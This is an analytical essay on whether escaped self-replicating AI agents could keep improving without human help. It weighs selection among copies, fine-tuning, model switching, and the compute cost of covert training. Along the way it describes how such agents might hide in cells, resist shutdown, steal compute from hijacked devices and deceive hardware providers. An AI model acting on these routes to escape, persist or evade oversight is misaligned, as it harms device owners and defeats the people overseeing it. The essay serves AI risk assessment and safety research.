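# Whether self-replicating AI agents could adapt and improve without human help

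## What it means for an escaped agent to adapt

A self-replicating AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to decide what to do and can copy itself onto other computers and start the copies running. An escaped agent is one that does this on computers that nobody responsible for it controls. Defenders, including device owners, security firms, AI and cloud companies, and governments, would try to find and remove it. They patch security holes and learn how an intruder behaves, so an agent that doesn't change after escaping should become easier to remove over time, while one that keeps learning might stay as hard to remove or become harder. But "adapting" can mean anything from trying a second command when the first one fails to training a more capable successor, and evidence that agents do the first does little to show whether they can do the second.

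### The model and the software around it

Most of the models at issue are large language models, which take in text and produce more text. How a model turns input into output depends on its weights, billions of numbers that developers set during training by running huge amounts of text through the model and gradually adjusting the numbers to improve its predictions. Using the model after training doesn't normally change its weights, so a model that solved a problem on Monday has no record of it on Tuesday unless a person or program gives it Monday's text again.

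A model can't copy a file without a scaffold (sometimes called a harness), which is ordinary software that gives the model tools, a memory and a loop in which to act. The scaffold gives the model its instructions and a description of the situation. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it on the computer and adds the result to the text, and the model writes the next command based on that result. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ stands for the weights and Σ for the scaffold with its prompts, memory, tools and control logic. They exclude the agent's working state, which includes its current plan and latest results. This state affects what the agent does next, but the agent usually discards it when the task ends.

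### The 2023 definition and its tests

The usual term for this worry, autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), comes from *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). The paper was produced at METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. ARA refers to agents' ability to acquire resources, copy themselves, and adapt to "novel challenges they encounter in the wild". Adaptation is the hardest of these to define. It also bears on one of the paper's reasons for concern, that people may find it much harder to put bounds on what a system can do once it is capable of ARA.

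The team built four simple agents on then-current models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and gave them 12 tasks. In one task, the agent had to fine-tune LLaMA, a language model from Meta, to handle longer texts. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights of an already trained model. In another, the agent had to write a new language-model agent. A third task, setting up an agent to restart automatically after a shutdown, has more to do with persistence than adaptation, because the restarted agent is no different from the one that stopped.

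The agents finished only the easiest of the 12 tasks and got partway through some harder ones. They couldn't count the dogs in a picture, for instance, though METR noted that GPT-4 might manage it with a different setup. METR's aim was to develop a method of testing. The results are now old, and the team warned that its tests could not rule out ARA in near-future agents.

In one example from the paper, an agent types "python", a common command for running Python programs, and gets an error because the machine has no such command. It then tries "python3", which works. An escaped agent could likewise find a new method when its usual one fails on a computer it has just reached. How much of that discovery would remain the next time it, or a copy of it, reached a similar machine?

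### Four things the agent could change

If the agent does nothing further, it loses the discovery when it loses its working state. The simplest remedy is to write a note, such as "on machines like this one, use python3". The note lasts as long as the file that holds it, and a copy of the agent inherits it if the file is copied too and the copy reads it before starting work. METR was already telling agents about notes from earlier instances in its 2023 prompts. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) describes a more formal version. After a failure, one component of the scaffold looks for the cause (a wrong date format, in the paper's example) and writes a lesson. When a similar task comes up, the scaffold finds the lesson and places it at the top of the model's input. The agent then picks its action a from π_θ(a | s, m, L), which depends on the situation s, the memory m and the lesson L,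 while the weights θ stay the same.

Alternatively, the agent could alter its scaffold. It might rewrite its start-up script to check which of the two commands exists before calling either, so that no model has to remember anything. The change would last until somebody overwrote the script, and copies made from the edited files would include it. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page from a research group at Northeastern University, describes a similar repair. OpenClaw is an open-source scaffold in which an agent keeps its identity, memory and operating rules in plain text files that it can edit. When a restart wiped out software that their browser needed, the lab's agents identified the missing libraries, installed them, and wrote a start-up script to stop the fault from recurring. The page is a lab's upbeat account of its own agents and doesn't count the repairs that went wrong, so it shows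 that agents can make such repairs but not how often they do.

Changing the weights is a bigger step. The agent could gather records of the times when its first method failed and another worked, and fine-tune its model on them. If that succeeded, the agent would look for alternatives without needing a note, and might do so even for commands that weren't in the records. Fine-tuning might also damage an unrelated skill, because weight updates have global effects, as Ren and colleagues point out. They also describe these updates as slow and expensive, while scaffold edits are quick and easier to undo. A cheaper form of fine-tuning called LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals fixed, but still requires suitable hardware and some money. The change lasts as long as the new weights do. Later copies inherit it if they take those weights with them, and copies that left earlier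 are unaffected.

Finally, the agent could keep its notes and scaffold but switch to a different model. A better model might never type the wrong command. The change lasts only as long as the agent can run or reach the new model, and a copy inherits it only if it has the same access. Very little of the improvement would be the agent's own work, since the gain would come from whoever trained the new model. The agent would keep its note about python3 but lose any habits that fine-tuning had put into the old weights.

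### Carrying a model or renting one

Not every escaped agent could make all four changes. Some would take their weights and run the model on hardware they had obtained. Others would pay to use a model on a company's computers, sending it text and receiving replies over the internet.

An agent that rents access to its model is very easy to copy. The March 2026 post *Personality Self-Replicators* says the files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 kilobytes, and anyone can download the rest of the scaffold for free. The post puts a model with 500 billion weights at a terabyte. Even with its logs and to-do lists, an agent that rents would probably have to move less than a millionth as much data as one that carried a large model. The post credits RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, with describing this case earlier as "API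 only".

An agent that rents its model never holds the weights, so it cannot retrain them itself. (Some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, but they keep the retrained weights and can close the account.) It can still switch to another model or provider almost as easily as it edits a note. The post's author expects a kind of evolution among such agents. Copies add things to their files, and those whose additions help them spread become more common, but they get more capable only within the limits of the models they rent.

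A carrier, by contrast, is free to retrain its model, but only if it can get the weights. Unless it escaped with a leading company's weights, or someone stole them for it, it has to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and retrain. The best of these may lag behind the frontier, the most capable models in existence at the time. So a carrier may be able to improve its own model but have a weaker one than a renter, whose model is improved by other people on their own schedule.

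### New tactics or more ability

The python3 discovery is tactical adaptation, because the agent found a new way to reach a goal with abilities it already had. Capability growth, by contrast, is a lasting gain in what the agent can do across many tasks. Writing the discovery down makes it last, but the discovery still helps with only one kind of obstacle.

Of the four changes, notes and scaffold edits roughly count as tactics, and new weights or a new model as growth, but there are exceptions. Fine-tuning that teaches a model one command changes the weights and adds almost nothing to its general ability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point in its discussion of AI systems that improve themselves, where it says that changing one component need not make the whole system better at research. A good enough scaffold edit, meanwhile, could help with many tasks.

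In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) try to specify how much an agent can improve while its weights stay fixed. They compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the scaffold to his workshop. Sharper tools let the hands do more without making them more dexterous. Their example is a coding agent that writes a script for testing changes in isolation and keeps it, so that in later rounds it can attempt fixes it previously could not check.

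The mathematics is short. Let V, a number between 0 and 1, measure the quality of the agent's work, let V₀ be its starting value, and let η₁, η₂, η₃ and so on be the gains from successive rounds of self-revision. The gains cannot add up to more than the room left at the start:

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V₀

If the rounds go on indefinitely, the gains must therefore shrink towards zero. The three then assume that a given set of weights W has its own ceiling, V*(W), which the model cannot exceed with any scaffold it can build. Below that ceiling, a better scaffold may still let the agent do work it couldn't do before, but the agent needs different weights to go beyond it.

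Running more copies doesn't raise the limit on what an escaped agent can do either. Picking the best answer from many agents gets only as far as the best single agent could get, though it gets there sooner. A majority vote could do better if the agents failed on different tasks, but in a test of 30 agents on models from one family, a majority failed 23 of 55 programming tasks, and there was at least one task that all 30 failed. An escaped agent whose copies all run the same weights would probably have the same problem. But the 30 agents differed only in model tier, the feedback they received and random variation, so the test can't show how a more varied population would perform.

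None of this settles how much an escaped agent could gain from its scaffold. An agent with frozen weights might be close to its ceiling when it escapes, or far below it. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that the ceiling is an assumption, and they have no direct way to measure what an agent could reach. They propose an experiment that would hold the model fixed and vary only the scaffold, but they have not run it.

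### How much of the work people did

Agents reported to improve themselves often rely on a good deal of human labour that the reports barely mention. Such agents lack what *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) calls "improvement autonomy", the ability to get better without people driving the process. A robot may carry out its tasks alone and still lack this ability. To identify the human contribution, one can ask who supplied the tasks, the feedback and the hardware, and who decided what to improve.

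In METR's 2023 tests, people chose the tasks, provided the accounts and graded the results. If an agent had managed to fine-tune LLaMA, it would have shown that it could carry out a training job on request. The test would not have shown whether the agent would have thought of doing this unprompted, or could have told afterwards that the new model was better.

Getting reliable feedback has been a problem for self-improving programs for decades. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, could rewrite its own problem-solving rules, but Ren and colleagues report that its success depended heavily on the user, who judged the output and removed unproductive rules. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) treats every current method as dependent on a reliable signal of improvement. The two kinds of adaptation differ in whether they come with such a signal. When the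 command "python" fails, the machine automatically returns an error message at once. An agent that reasons a little worse than it could gets no such message, and would have to build a trustworthy test of its own ability before it could tell whether retraining had helped or harmed it.

Hardware is easy to overlook because laboratories already have it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* allows that self-improvement can count as autonomous while it runs on human infrastructure, as long as one specifies where people are involved and how much. Hardware matters more for an escaped agent, which would have to buy or take processors and keep them long enough to finish improving itself.

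*RSI-Env* (2026), an environment for testing self-improving agents, varies how much the agent must decide for itself about what to improve. In one setting, the agent is given a named benchmark and receives scores on it as it works. In another, it is given only a broad area of ability and must find a concrete problem and its own evidence of progress. In the most open setting, it must also choose the direction. An escaped agent would be in that last position, with no one to give it a benchmark.

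*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) separates autonomy, meaning who selects and carries out the changes, from effectiveness, meaning what the changes achieve, and each needs its own evidence. By Bau Lab's account, its agents chose to fix the browser and could tell whether they had succeeded by checking whether the fault was gone. People supplied little beyond the servers and the rented models, but the agents gained only a working browser. A training run that researchers design, pay for and grade can produce a far larger gain without showing what the model would have done alone.

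## The arguments for continued improvement and for a frozen agent

People who expect an escaped agent to keep improving think it could get feedback, variety and money from its surroundings without people supplying them. People who expect it to stay about as capable as on the day it escaped think that training takes more hardware than an agent in hiding could keep, and that defenders would be using newer models in the meantime. Much of the debate took place on forums, where many participants were arguing about whether escaped agents are dangerous. That is a slightly different question, because an agent could do a lot of damage without improving, and one that improved every month could still fall further behind the frontier.

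### Survival as feedback

An escaped agent would have nobody to tell it whether a change to itself had helped, but survival might take the place of that feedback. Defenders will find and delete some copies, while others will last long enough to copy themselves. If the surviving copies differ in some way from the deleted ones and pass that difference on, later copies should on average be harder to remove than earlier ones.

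*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) examines security threats to agents that modify themselves. It lists selection pressure and environmental outcomes among the signals that can guide those changes, along with numerical rewards and written criticism. By its definition, a self-evolving agent must decide for itself when and what to change, though people may set outer limits. The definition does not establish how much an agent could learn from survival alone.

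An agent could probably not learn much from the loss of any one copy, because a copy that vanishes can't report why. The owner of the computer may have noticed odd network traffic, or may have wiped the machine before selling it. Suppose an agent has two versions of itself, one that survives a month on 50% of machines and one that survives on 55%. It would have to follow about 1,600 copies of each version to tell which was better, by the usual statistical conventions (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference). If the new version survived on 90% of machines, about 20 copies of each would be enough. Survival is therefore a decent way to detect a trick that gets past a common defence, but a poor way to detect a slight gain in reasoning, which might not affect survival at all.

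### Many copies with the same weights

A thousand copies can try a thousand things at once, and any copy that finds something that works can share it with the others. A population might therefore learn much faster than a single agent.

Some evidence suggests that copies try different things. Import AI (2026), Jack Clark's newsletter, quotes a study of an AI-driven worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. When the first attempts on a machine failed, other copies tried again, "each sampling a fresh reasoning trajectory". Copies with identical weights can do this because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same model may attack the same machine in a different way.

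If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt to break into a machine has a 5% chance of success, 50 independent attempts have a 92% chance of at least one success. The population breaks into more machines this way, but it hasn't learned anything, and the fiftieth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. If the chance of success is zero because the model lacks some necessary piece of knowledge, more copies don't help.

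Sceptics can also point out that exact copying produces no variation for selection to work on. If every copy starts with the same weights, notes and scaffold, some will still outlast others, but only through luck, and their descendants will inherit nothing that the rest lack. Random sampling can lead one copy to a better line of reasoning, but that reasoning is lost unless the copy writes it down. If it does, and its descendants read the note, selection can act on differences in notes, but the weights stay identical unless some copy retrains them.

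A copy can easily pass notes to its own descendants, but it needs a communication channel to share them with copies elsewhere. Defenders who found the channel could use it to locate other copies or plant false lessons. Copies might also spread false lessons by accident, since a copy that misunderstands why it succeeded can pass on its mistake. An agent could communicate less to stay hidden, but then its copies would learn more slowly from one another.

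### Selection and the 60% estimate

Selection is central to the case that Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, made on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI agent becomes able to earn enough to pay for the computers it runs on.
2. It also achieves "full adaptation", meaning that it can hide successfully and resist shutdown.
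3. Nobody can then remove every copy, and any copy that remains can spread again.
4. The copies compete, so the more capable ones and those better at preserving themselves become more common.
5. People therefore lose control, gradually and irreversibly.

Segerie's 60% is his probability that an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control would follow if AI reached ARA with full adaptation. It isn't the probability that an agent will get that far, that an escaped agent will improve, or that humanity will die out. Segerie introduces the number with "I feel" and gives no calculation for it. He also thought that early versions, with incomplete adaptation, would probably be "very dumb" and that people could stop them if they caused enough disruption.

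The condition matters more here than the number, because whether an escaped agent could adapt is what is in dispute. The post's example of adaptation is also modest. An agent might fine-tune itself slightly to avoid detection by SHA-256, a standard method of computing a short fingerprint from a file. Security software can recognise a known file by its fingerprint, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so an agent could do this without becoming more capable.

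The speed of selection depends on how large an advantage a change gives. If one copy in a thousand has a change that lets it leave 5% more descendants per generation than the others, copies with that change would need about 140 generations to make up half the population. If the change doubled the number of descendants, 10 generations would be enough. This again favours big tactical breakthroughs over small gains in ability, though defenders might block a new tactic before it had spread.

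In the discussion under his post, Segerie agreed that evolution is very slow compared with deliberate design. He expected improvement to come mainly from the open-source community, whose members would find practical ways to compress models and run them across many machines. He may well be right, but the agents would then depend mainly on human work to improve.

Selection needn't favour general ability. A larger model is slower to copy and needs better hardware, so a small model that spreads quickly could crowd out a more intelligent one. Segerie mentions that copies might learn to play dead to avoid elimination, as programs have done in simulations of evolution, but this wouldn't show that they were becoming more intelligent. Some people who worry about AI worms accept all this but think an agent could do great harm if it were good only at breaking in, copying itself and hiding, much as a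 virus can with very few abilities.

### What money could buy

METR, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each described how AI systems might escape human control. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) finds the same main abilities in their accounts: acquiring resources, replicating and self-improving. These abilities could form a loop in which the agent earns money, rents computers, runs more copies of itself, and uses some of the computing power to improve itself so that it can earn more.

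Segerie's version leaves out improvement. He asks whether an agent can keep earning $1 an hour if a processor costs $1 an hour. If it can, the number of copies might grow exponentially for a while, though he expects it to level off. But this would only produce more copies of the same agent. To become more capable, the agent would have to spend its surplus on training and get a better model as a result.

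In *AI Replication*, Rohlf (2024) argues that freelance work, or the rewards companies offer for reporting software flaws, could probably keep an agent running and let it fine-tune its model for narrow uses. He doubts that such work would pay for training new models. A steady income from ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) might in theory, but it would attract the attention of police and security researchers. He adds that an agent short of money could save resources by accepting less precise and less accurate results, so it might get worse rather than improve.

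*The Agentic Clusterfuck*, a 2026 forum post, doubts that an escaped agent could cover its costs. Any firm could start a new AI worker for less than the escaped agent needs to keep running, so the agent would have trouble finding paid work. Turning to crime wouldn't solve this, because cartels and hostile intelligence agencies could run their own agents with many of the same advantages that firms have.

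This assumes, however, that the agent pays for its computers. An agent that steals computing power has very low costs, while defenders have to pay for theirs. But the agent may not be able to steal as much as it needs. Neglected computers are mostly ordinary ones, which can run small models but are of little use for training large ones. Processors suited to training are expensive to leave idle, so their owners have good reason to notice when someone else is using them.

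A human partner could remove several of these obstacles, for example by providing the first computers in return for a share of the profits. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes between worms that people release deliberately and agents that replicate on their own initiative. Agents acting on their own initiative face extra barriers, including getting hold of weights and specialised hardware, and current systems may have no lasting motive to replicate. If a criminal retrained a worm every week, its improvement would still depend on human help.

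### Training while in hiding

A reply to Segerie's post argues the opposite. An escaped agent would have to live at the fringes of society and constantly fend off attempts to find it and shut it down. To stay relevant, it would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with far less computing power. If it grew large enough to spend serious money, it would also have to fool law enforcement. The reply accepts that a superintelligence could do all this, but calls the threat overrated for models of around human ability or slightly above.

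This is a good reason to think the agent would improve more slowly than the frontier, but it doesn't show that the agent would stop improving. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases the agent would fall further behind the frontier every year.

One reason to think an agent would remain frozen is that training a large model is harder to spread out than running one. Each copy of a model can run alone, but training requires many processors to work on the same weights and keep exchanging updates, so companies usually put them together on very fast connections. Training also takes suitable data and enough expertise to notice when a run is going wrong. A sufficiently capable agent might provide the expertise itself, so that part of the argument weakens as models improve, but the agent would still need the processors.

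*Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, another forum post, describes the resulting conflict between a rogue AI's need to hide, to improve itself and to accumulate resources. A large training run would make the AI easier to spot, but without one it would gain no advantage over other AI systems. Accumulating resources would also make it more visible and would take time away from improvement. The AI could do the three in turn, but that would take longer, and its competitors wouldn't wait. The post compares the AI to an AI startup that must also conceal its owners and aims.

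A commenter objected that large training runs are easy to keep secret, since the public knows nothing about the runs at SSI or Thinking Machines, two AI startups. The post's author answered that the companies' data-centre providers presumably know who their customers are. Both points seem right. A startup can hide its methods from the public and still give its provider its real name, but an escaped agent would have to deceive the provider.

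Getting hardware for training might not be difficult on a small scale. In the discussion of Segerie's post, one participant reported renting three machines, each with eight of Nvidia's H100 data-centre processors, without any identity check. It's only an anecdote, but it suggests that an agent with money could get enough hardware for modest fine-tuning. Twenty-four processors are far too few to train a frontier model. An agent would therefore find it very hard to stay hidden during a large training run, but may have little difficulty during a small one, such as training a LoRA on records of failed break-ins.

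### Whether authorities could shut the agents down

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), citing METR's 2024 work, describes replication as a way for AI systems to operate beyond human control and oversight. It warns that once an AI could replicate reliably, shutting down servers or monitoring requests to hosted models would no longer work, and people might permanently lose control. The claim about monitoring is too strong for an agent that rents its model, since all its reasoning passes through the provider's computers, but it applies better to an agent that has its own copy of the model's weights.

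Others in the 2024 discussion gave a more practical account of how agents might survive. The agents could recruit people to buy processors in shops, have online orders delivered through intermediaries, or set up fake startups. They could also divide themselves into dozens or hundreds of cells with different security arrangements, so that the discovery of one wouldn't expose the rest. Governments have found it very hard to eliminate insurgent groups and hacker networks completely, even with great effort. The agents could also move to any countries with laxer rules.

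The person who made most of this case thought that roughly human-level agents might be difficult to shut down fully, but he did not think they could take even 5% of the world's AI processors or compete with a well-funded company. He expected their position to worsen as manufacturers and governments took more care over who got new chips. He was answering a sceptic who had argued that such agents would be easier to detect and shut down the more labour they had.

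Survival without much improvement seems quite plausible. Small, separate cells of agents are hard to eliminate, but training a large model requires bringing processors together, or at least sending a great deal of data between them, which would make the agents easier to detect.

A test of replication can't stand in for a test of adaptation. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks listed autonomous replication as a capability to track. According to the sceptical reply to Segerie, researchers introduced autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) mainly as a concrete benchmark that roughly tracks other dangers, and people later came to treat it as a threat in its own right. Buying computers and starting copies is a fairly low bar, while expert hacking and self-improvement are harder and matter more to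 how much harm an agent could do.

Another participant defended the low bar because a model that can't even replicate probably can't do much worse things on its own, so a failed test is reassuring. A model that passes may need only moderate skill at self-improvement, including training successors, to become a serious worry, and a tester would struggle to rule out the many ways it could improve. A replication test therefore becomes less useful once models start to pass it, and tests of adaptation and general autonomy are then more informative.

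### Defenders with newer models

A frozen agent's methods would work on fewer and fewer machines, because AI companies would keep releasing better models and defenders would use them to find and repair security holes. Rohlf expected this in 2024, when he argued that AI would help defenders a great deal and attackers only marginally. A sceptic of AI worms argued in 2026 that if one frontier model attacks a system repeatedly and another repairs every hole the first one finds, a worm running on a weaker model shouldn't be able to get in.

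The argument is strong for systems that somebody defends in this way. But many organisations don't install the fixes they already have, and an agent looking for somewhere to run can choose the worst-protected machines. How quickly defenders fix those machines is an empirical question. Import AI suggests that people may have to release their own AI agents onto the internet to act like white blood cells against hostile ones. These would at least reach machines whose owners do nothing.

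The agent might also get newer models by renting or downloading them. Defenders would usually have the best models first, but the gap between them and the agent needn't keep growing.

A deliberate slowdown by the leading companies would narrow the gap between their AI and escaped agents. Human AI projects have employees, offices and bank accounts, so they are easier to restrain than agents with none of these. One participant in the 2024 discussion guessed that powerful rogue AIs might make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to work. The sceptic answered that a world able to coordinate on a slowdown could also restrict escaped agents. That isn't obviously true, because a government can order a company to stop but has to find an escaped agent first.

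### Observations that would separate the two views

The most informative test would compare a late copy of an escaped agent with the original. A researcher could give both the same unfamiliar tasks, unrelated to hiding or breaking in, first with the late copy's notes and scaffold and then without them. If the late copy did better only with its notes and scaffold, its weights hadn't improved. If it still did better without them, the researcher would need to find out where its weights came from, because an agent that had downloaded a newer open-weight model could pass this test without having trained anything.

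Defenders could also track an agent's success rate after they fix a vulnerability it relied on. A frozen agent might recover by trying other methods it already knew, but its success rate should fall over a long series of fixes. If the rate kept recovering, and no person had edited the agent or released a better model in the meantime, that would be evidence of continued adaptation. The evidence would be stronger if later copies recovered faster than earlier ones.

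To test for selection, investigators would need to trace which copies descended from which. They could then check whether particular changes spread because they helped copies survive or because the first copy to reach a large network happened to carry them. Luck would be a poor explanation if the same useful change arose and spread in several unconnected lines of descent.

The clearest evidence for capability growth would be an agent deciding on a training run, paying for it, finishing it on hardware the agent had obtained itself, and then correctly judging that the new model was better than the old one. If agents survived for years with money and access to processors and none managed this, the case for a frozen agent would look much stronger.

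## What it would cost an escaped agent to retrain or replace its model

How much a training run costs depends mainly on how much arithmetic it takes. Researchers count this in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, and estimate it with a simple rule:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it reads and writes. To process one token, the model multiplies by each weight and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per weight. Training also works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about four more operations per weight. If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, the rule counts only those. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research institute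 that tracks trends in AI, applies the rule to INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, and gets 6 × 10²² FLOP.

### Three training runs

The running times below are rough calculations from this rule, assuming that an H100 processor does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, less than half its advertised maximum. They are not published estimates.

Suppose an escaped agent carries a model with 9 billion parameters and has saved 10 million tokens of records from its own work, perhaps 7 million words. Fine-tuning the model once on all of them takes 6 × (9 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 5.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 20 to 25 minutes on one H100.

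Memory is a tighter limit than time here. At two bytes each, the weights take up 18 gigabytes (GB), and an H100 typically has 80 GB. But standard training also stores a proposed change and some running averages for every weight, for a total of about 16 bytes per weight, or 144 GB. The agent could fit the job on one chip by using LoRA, which needs this extra storage only for the small set of weights it adds.

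Fine-tuning on saved records works only if the agent has good records. In reinforcement learning, the model instead attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This costs more because the model has to generate the attempts first. INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project, trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way with the help of more than 800 machines. According to Epoch AI, it used four times as much computing power to generate attempts as to train on them. This was partly because the project discarded any group of attempts that all scored the same, since the model could learn nothing from them.

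If the 9-billion-parameter agent made 16 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, using 10,000 tokens per attempt, it would have 160 million tokens to train on. Training on them would take 8.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. If generating them takes four times as much compute, as it did for INTELLECT-2, the whole job would need about 30 hours on one H100. It would probably take longer in practice, because a chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. The agent would also have to find or write the 1,000 tasks and a program to score them.

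According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run produced xAI's Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though Epoch labels this estimate speculative. One H100 GPU would need about 40,000 years to do that much computation.

### Two million hijacked devices

An agent that couldn't get enough H100s might try to use a huge number of ordinary devices instead. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from Anthropic, looked at whether small models could spread among cheap household electronics such as Android TV boxes. Their example of a large fleet is Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices at its peak. Zhou and Freeman estimate that a fleet this size could run about 133,000 copies of Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B, with 15 devices sharing each copy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating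 AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. Together the copies would generate text about as fast as 40 H100s. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech report on the study, gives this as an upper limit.

If the fleet could train a model as fast as 40 H100s could, it would do about 5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, and a training run the size of Grok 4's would take it a thousand years (own arithmetic).

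Even this estimate is far too generous. The figure of 40 comes from comparing speeds at generating text, which leaves most of an H100's arithmetic capacity unused. Gemma4-26B-A4B uses roughly 4 billion of its 26 billion weights for each token, and in Anthropic's test 15 TV boxes together produced 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, 133,000 groups of 15 boxes would do about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the same as a single H100 during training. The boxes might do more arithmetic in training than in this test, because their processors were probably also idle much of the time. But the test only shows that the fleet could do the work of one H100, which brings the estimate back to 40,000 years.

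The boxes also have little memory, with no more than 4 GB each in the test. Training all of Gemma's weights in the usual way would take about 420 GB, so more than 100 boxes would have to share each copy instead of 15, even if they used all their memory for training.

Home internet connections would also slow training. The 15 boxes in the test shared a local network, but hijacked boxes would mostly be in different homes. In ordinary training, the machines compare their proposed changes to every weight after each batch of text. Epoch AI puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits per second. At that speed, a 9-billion-parameter model would need about 2 hours and 40 minutes of communication after every batch (own arithmetic, using Epoch AI's method). For DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, Epoch AI calculates eight days per batch and about 5,000 years for the whole run. The traffic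 would also make the fleet easier to find. According to Tom's Hardware, sending out the weights and keeping the devices in contact would make the fleet very easy to detect even without training.

### What training over the internet changes

Researchers have found ways to train with much less communication. In DiLoCo, a method from 2023, each machine trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before comparing results with the others. This cuts the traffic by a factor of 500 and makes the model only slightly worse. Later versions also compress what the machines send, from 32 bits per weight to as few as 4, and send it while training continues. With 4-bit compression, an exchange takes 20 minutes instead of 2 hours and 40 minutes, and the machines need one only every few hundred steps. Machines training a LoRA with 50 million added weights could exchange those weights in under a minute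 without compression.

DiLoCo gets less efficient as the number of machines grows. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured how it performs with larger models and more machines. Epoch AI calculates from their results that training on eight machines instead of one has the same effect as dividing the computing power by 1.5. If the pattern continued, training on 10,000 machines would take six times as much arithmetic as training an equally good model in a single data centre.

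DiLoCo also requires each machine to hold a whole copy of the model, which rules out a TV box for all but very small models. Other methods split the model between machines. Pluralis Research, a company developing such methods, trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model through a network of volunteers. Consumer graphics cards can join such a network, but they are much more powerful than the processor in a $55 TV box.

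The biggest obstacle is how much computing power a network can gather. Templar, the largest active network that Epoch AI found, manages about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. That is more than 50 times the generous figure for the hijacked fleet, but about 300 times less than a frontier data centre. The largest models that anyone has trained from scratch over the internet took roughly a thousandth of the computing power used to train Grok 4. These projects have been growing by about 20 times a year, against 5 times for frontier training, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen. It thinks the problem of slow connections is solvable but doesn't expect the networks to gather enough processors this decade. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, the researcher Ege Erdil is more pessimistic about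 the connections and calls frontier training on ordinary computers almost impossible, though he thinks several small data centres might manage it together.

An escaped agent would probably get more out of linking small data centres than out of hijacking TV boxes. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between companies that spread a training run across their own data centres and communities that train over the internet. The companies have made faster progress recently. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a method called Decoupled DiLoCo that trains a model across distant sites at ordinary internet speeds, more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation methods. An agent could use similar methods to train on a few machines rented from each of several providers, so that no provider would see a suspiciously large order. This weakens the argument that an agent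 would give itself away by having to gather its processors in one place, but the agent would still need as many processors.

Reinforcement learning is the easiest kind of training to spread across many machines. They can generate attempts with a version of the model that is a few updates old, so they don't have to wait for each other. Even the hijacked fleet could do this. At 0.39 tokens per second, a group of 15 boxes would take about seven hours to produce one 10,000-token attempt, but 133,000 groups could produce 133,000 attempts in that time. A few rented H100s could then train the model on the results. But an agent with money to rent H100s would hardly need the boxes, because renting is much easier than taking over two million devices. At the $1 an hour per processor that Segerie used in his example, 40 H100s would cost $40 an hour.

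### Downloading a better model

The agent could also wait for someone else to train a better model and release the weights. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The gap in scores is similar to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and got a similar result for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which matched what GPT-5.4 had achieved 3.4 months earlier.

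The lag may be longer in the abilities an escaped agent would rely on most. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model trails by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The forum post *how far behind are open models* argues that the general gap is almost twice as large as it appears on public benchmarks, because open models do worse on tests their developers can't see. It adds that some of this shortfall may be due to hosting companies running the open models badly.

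Still, an agent that switched to each new open-weight model would stay only some months behind the frontier. It wouldn't have to do any training, and the download is free, but it would need somewhere to run the new model.

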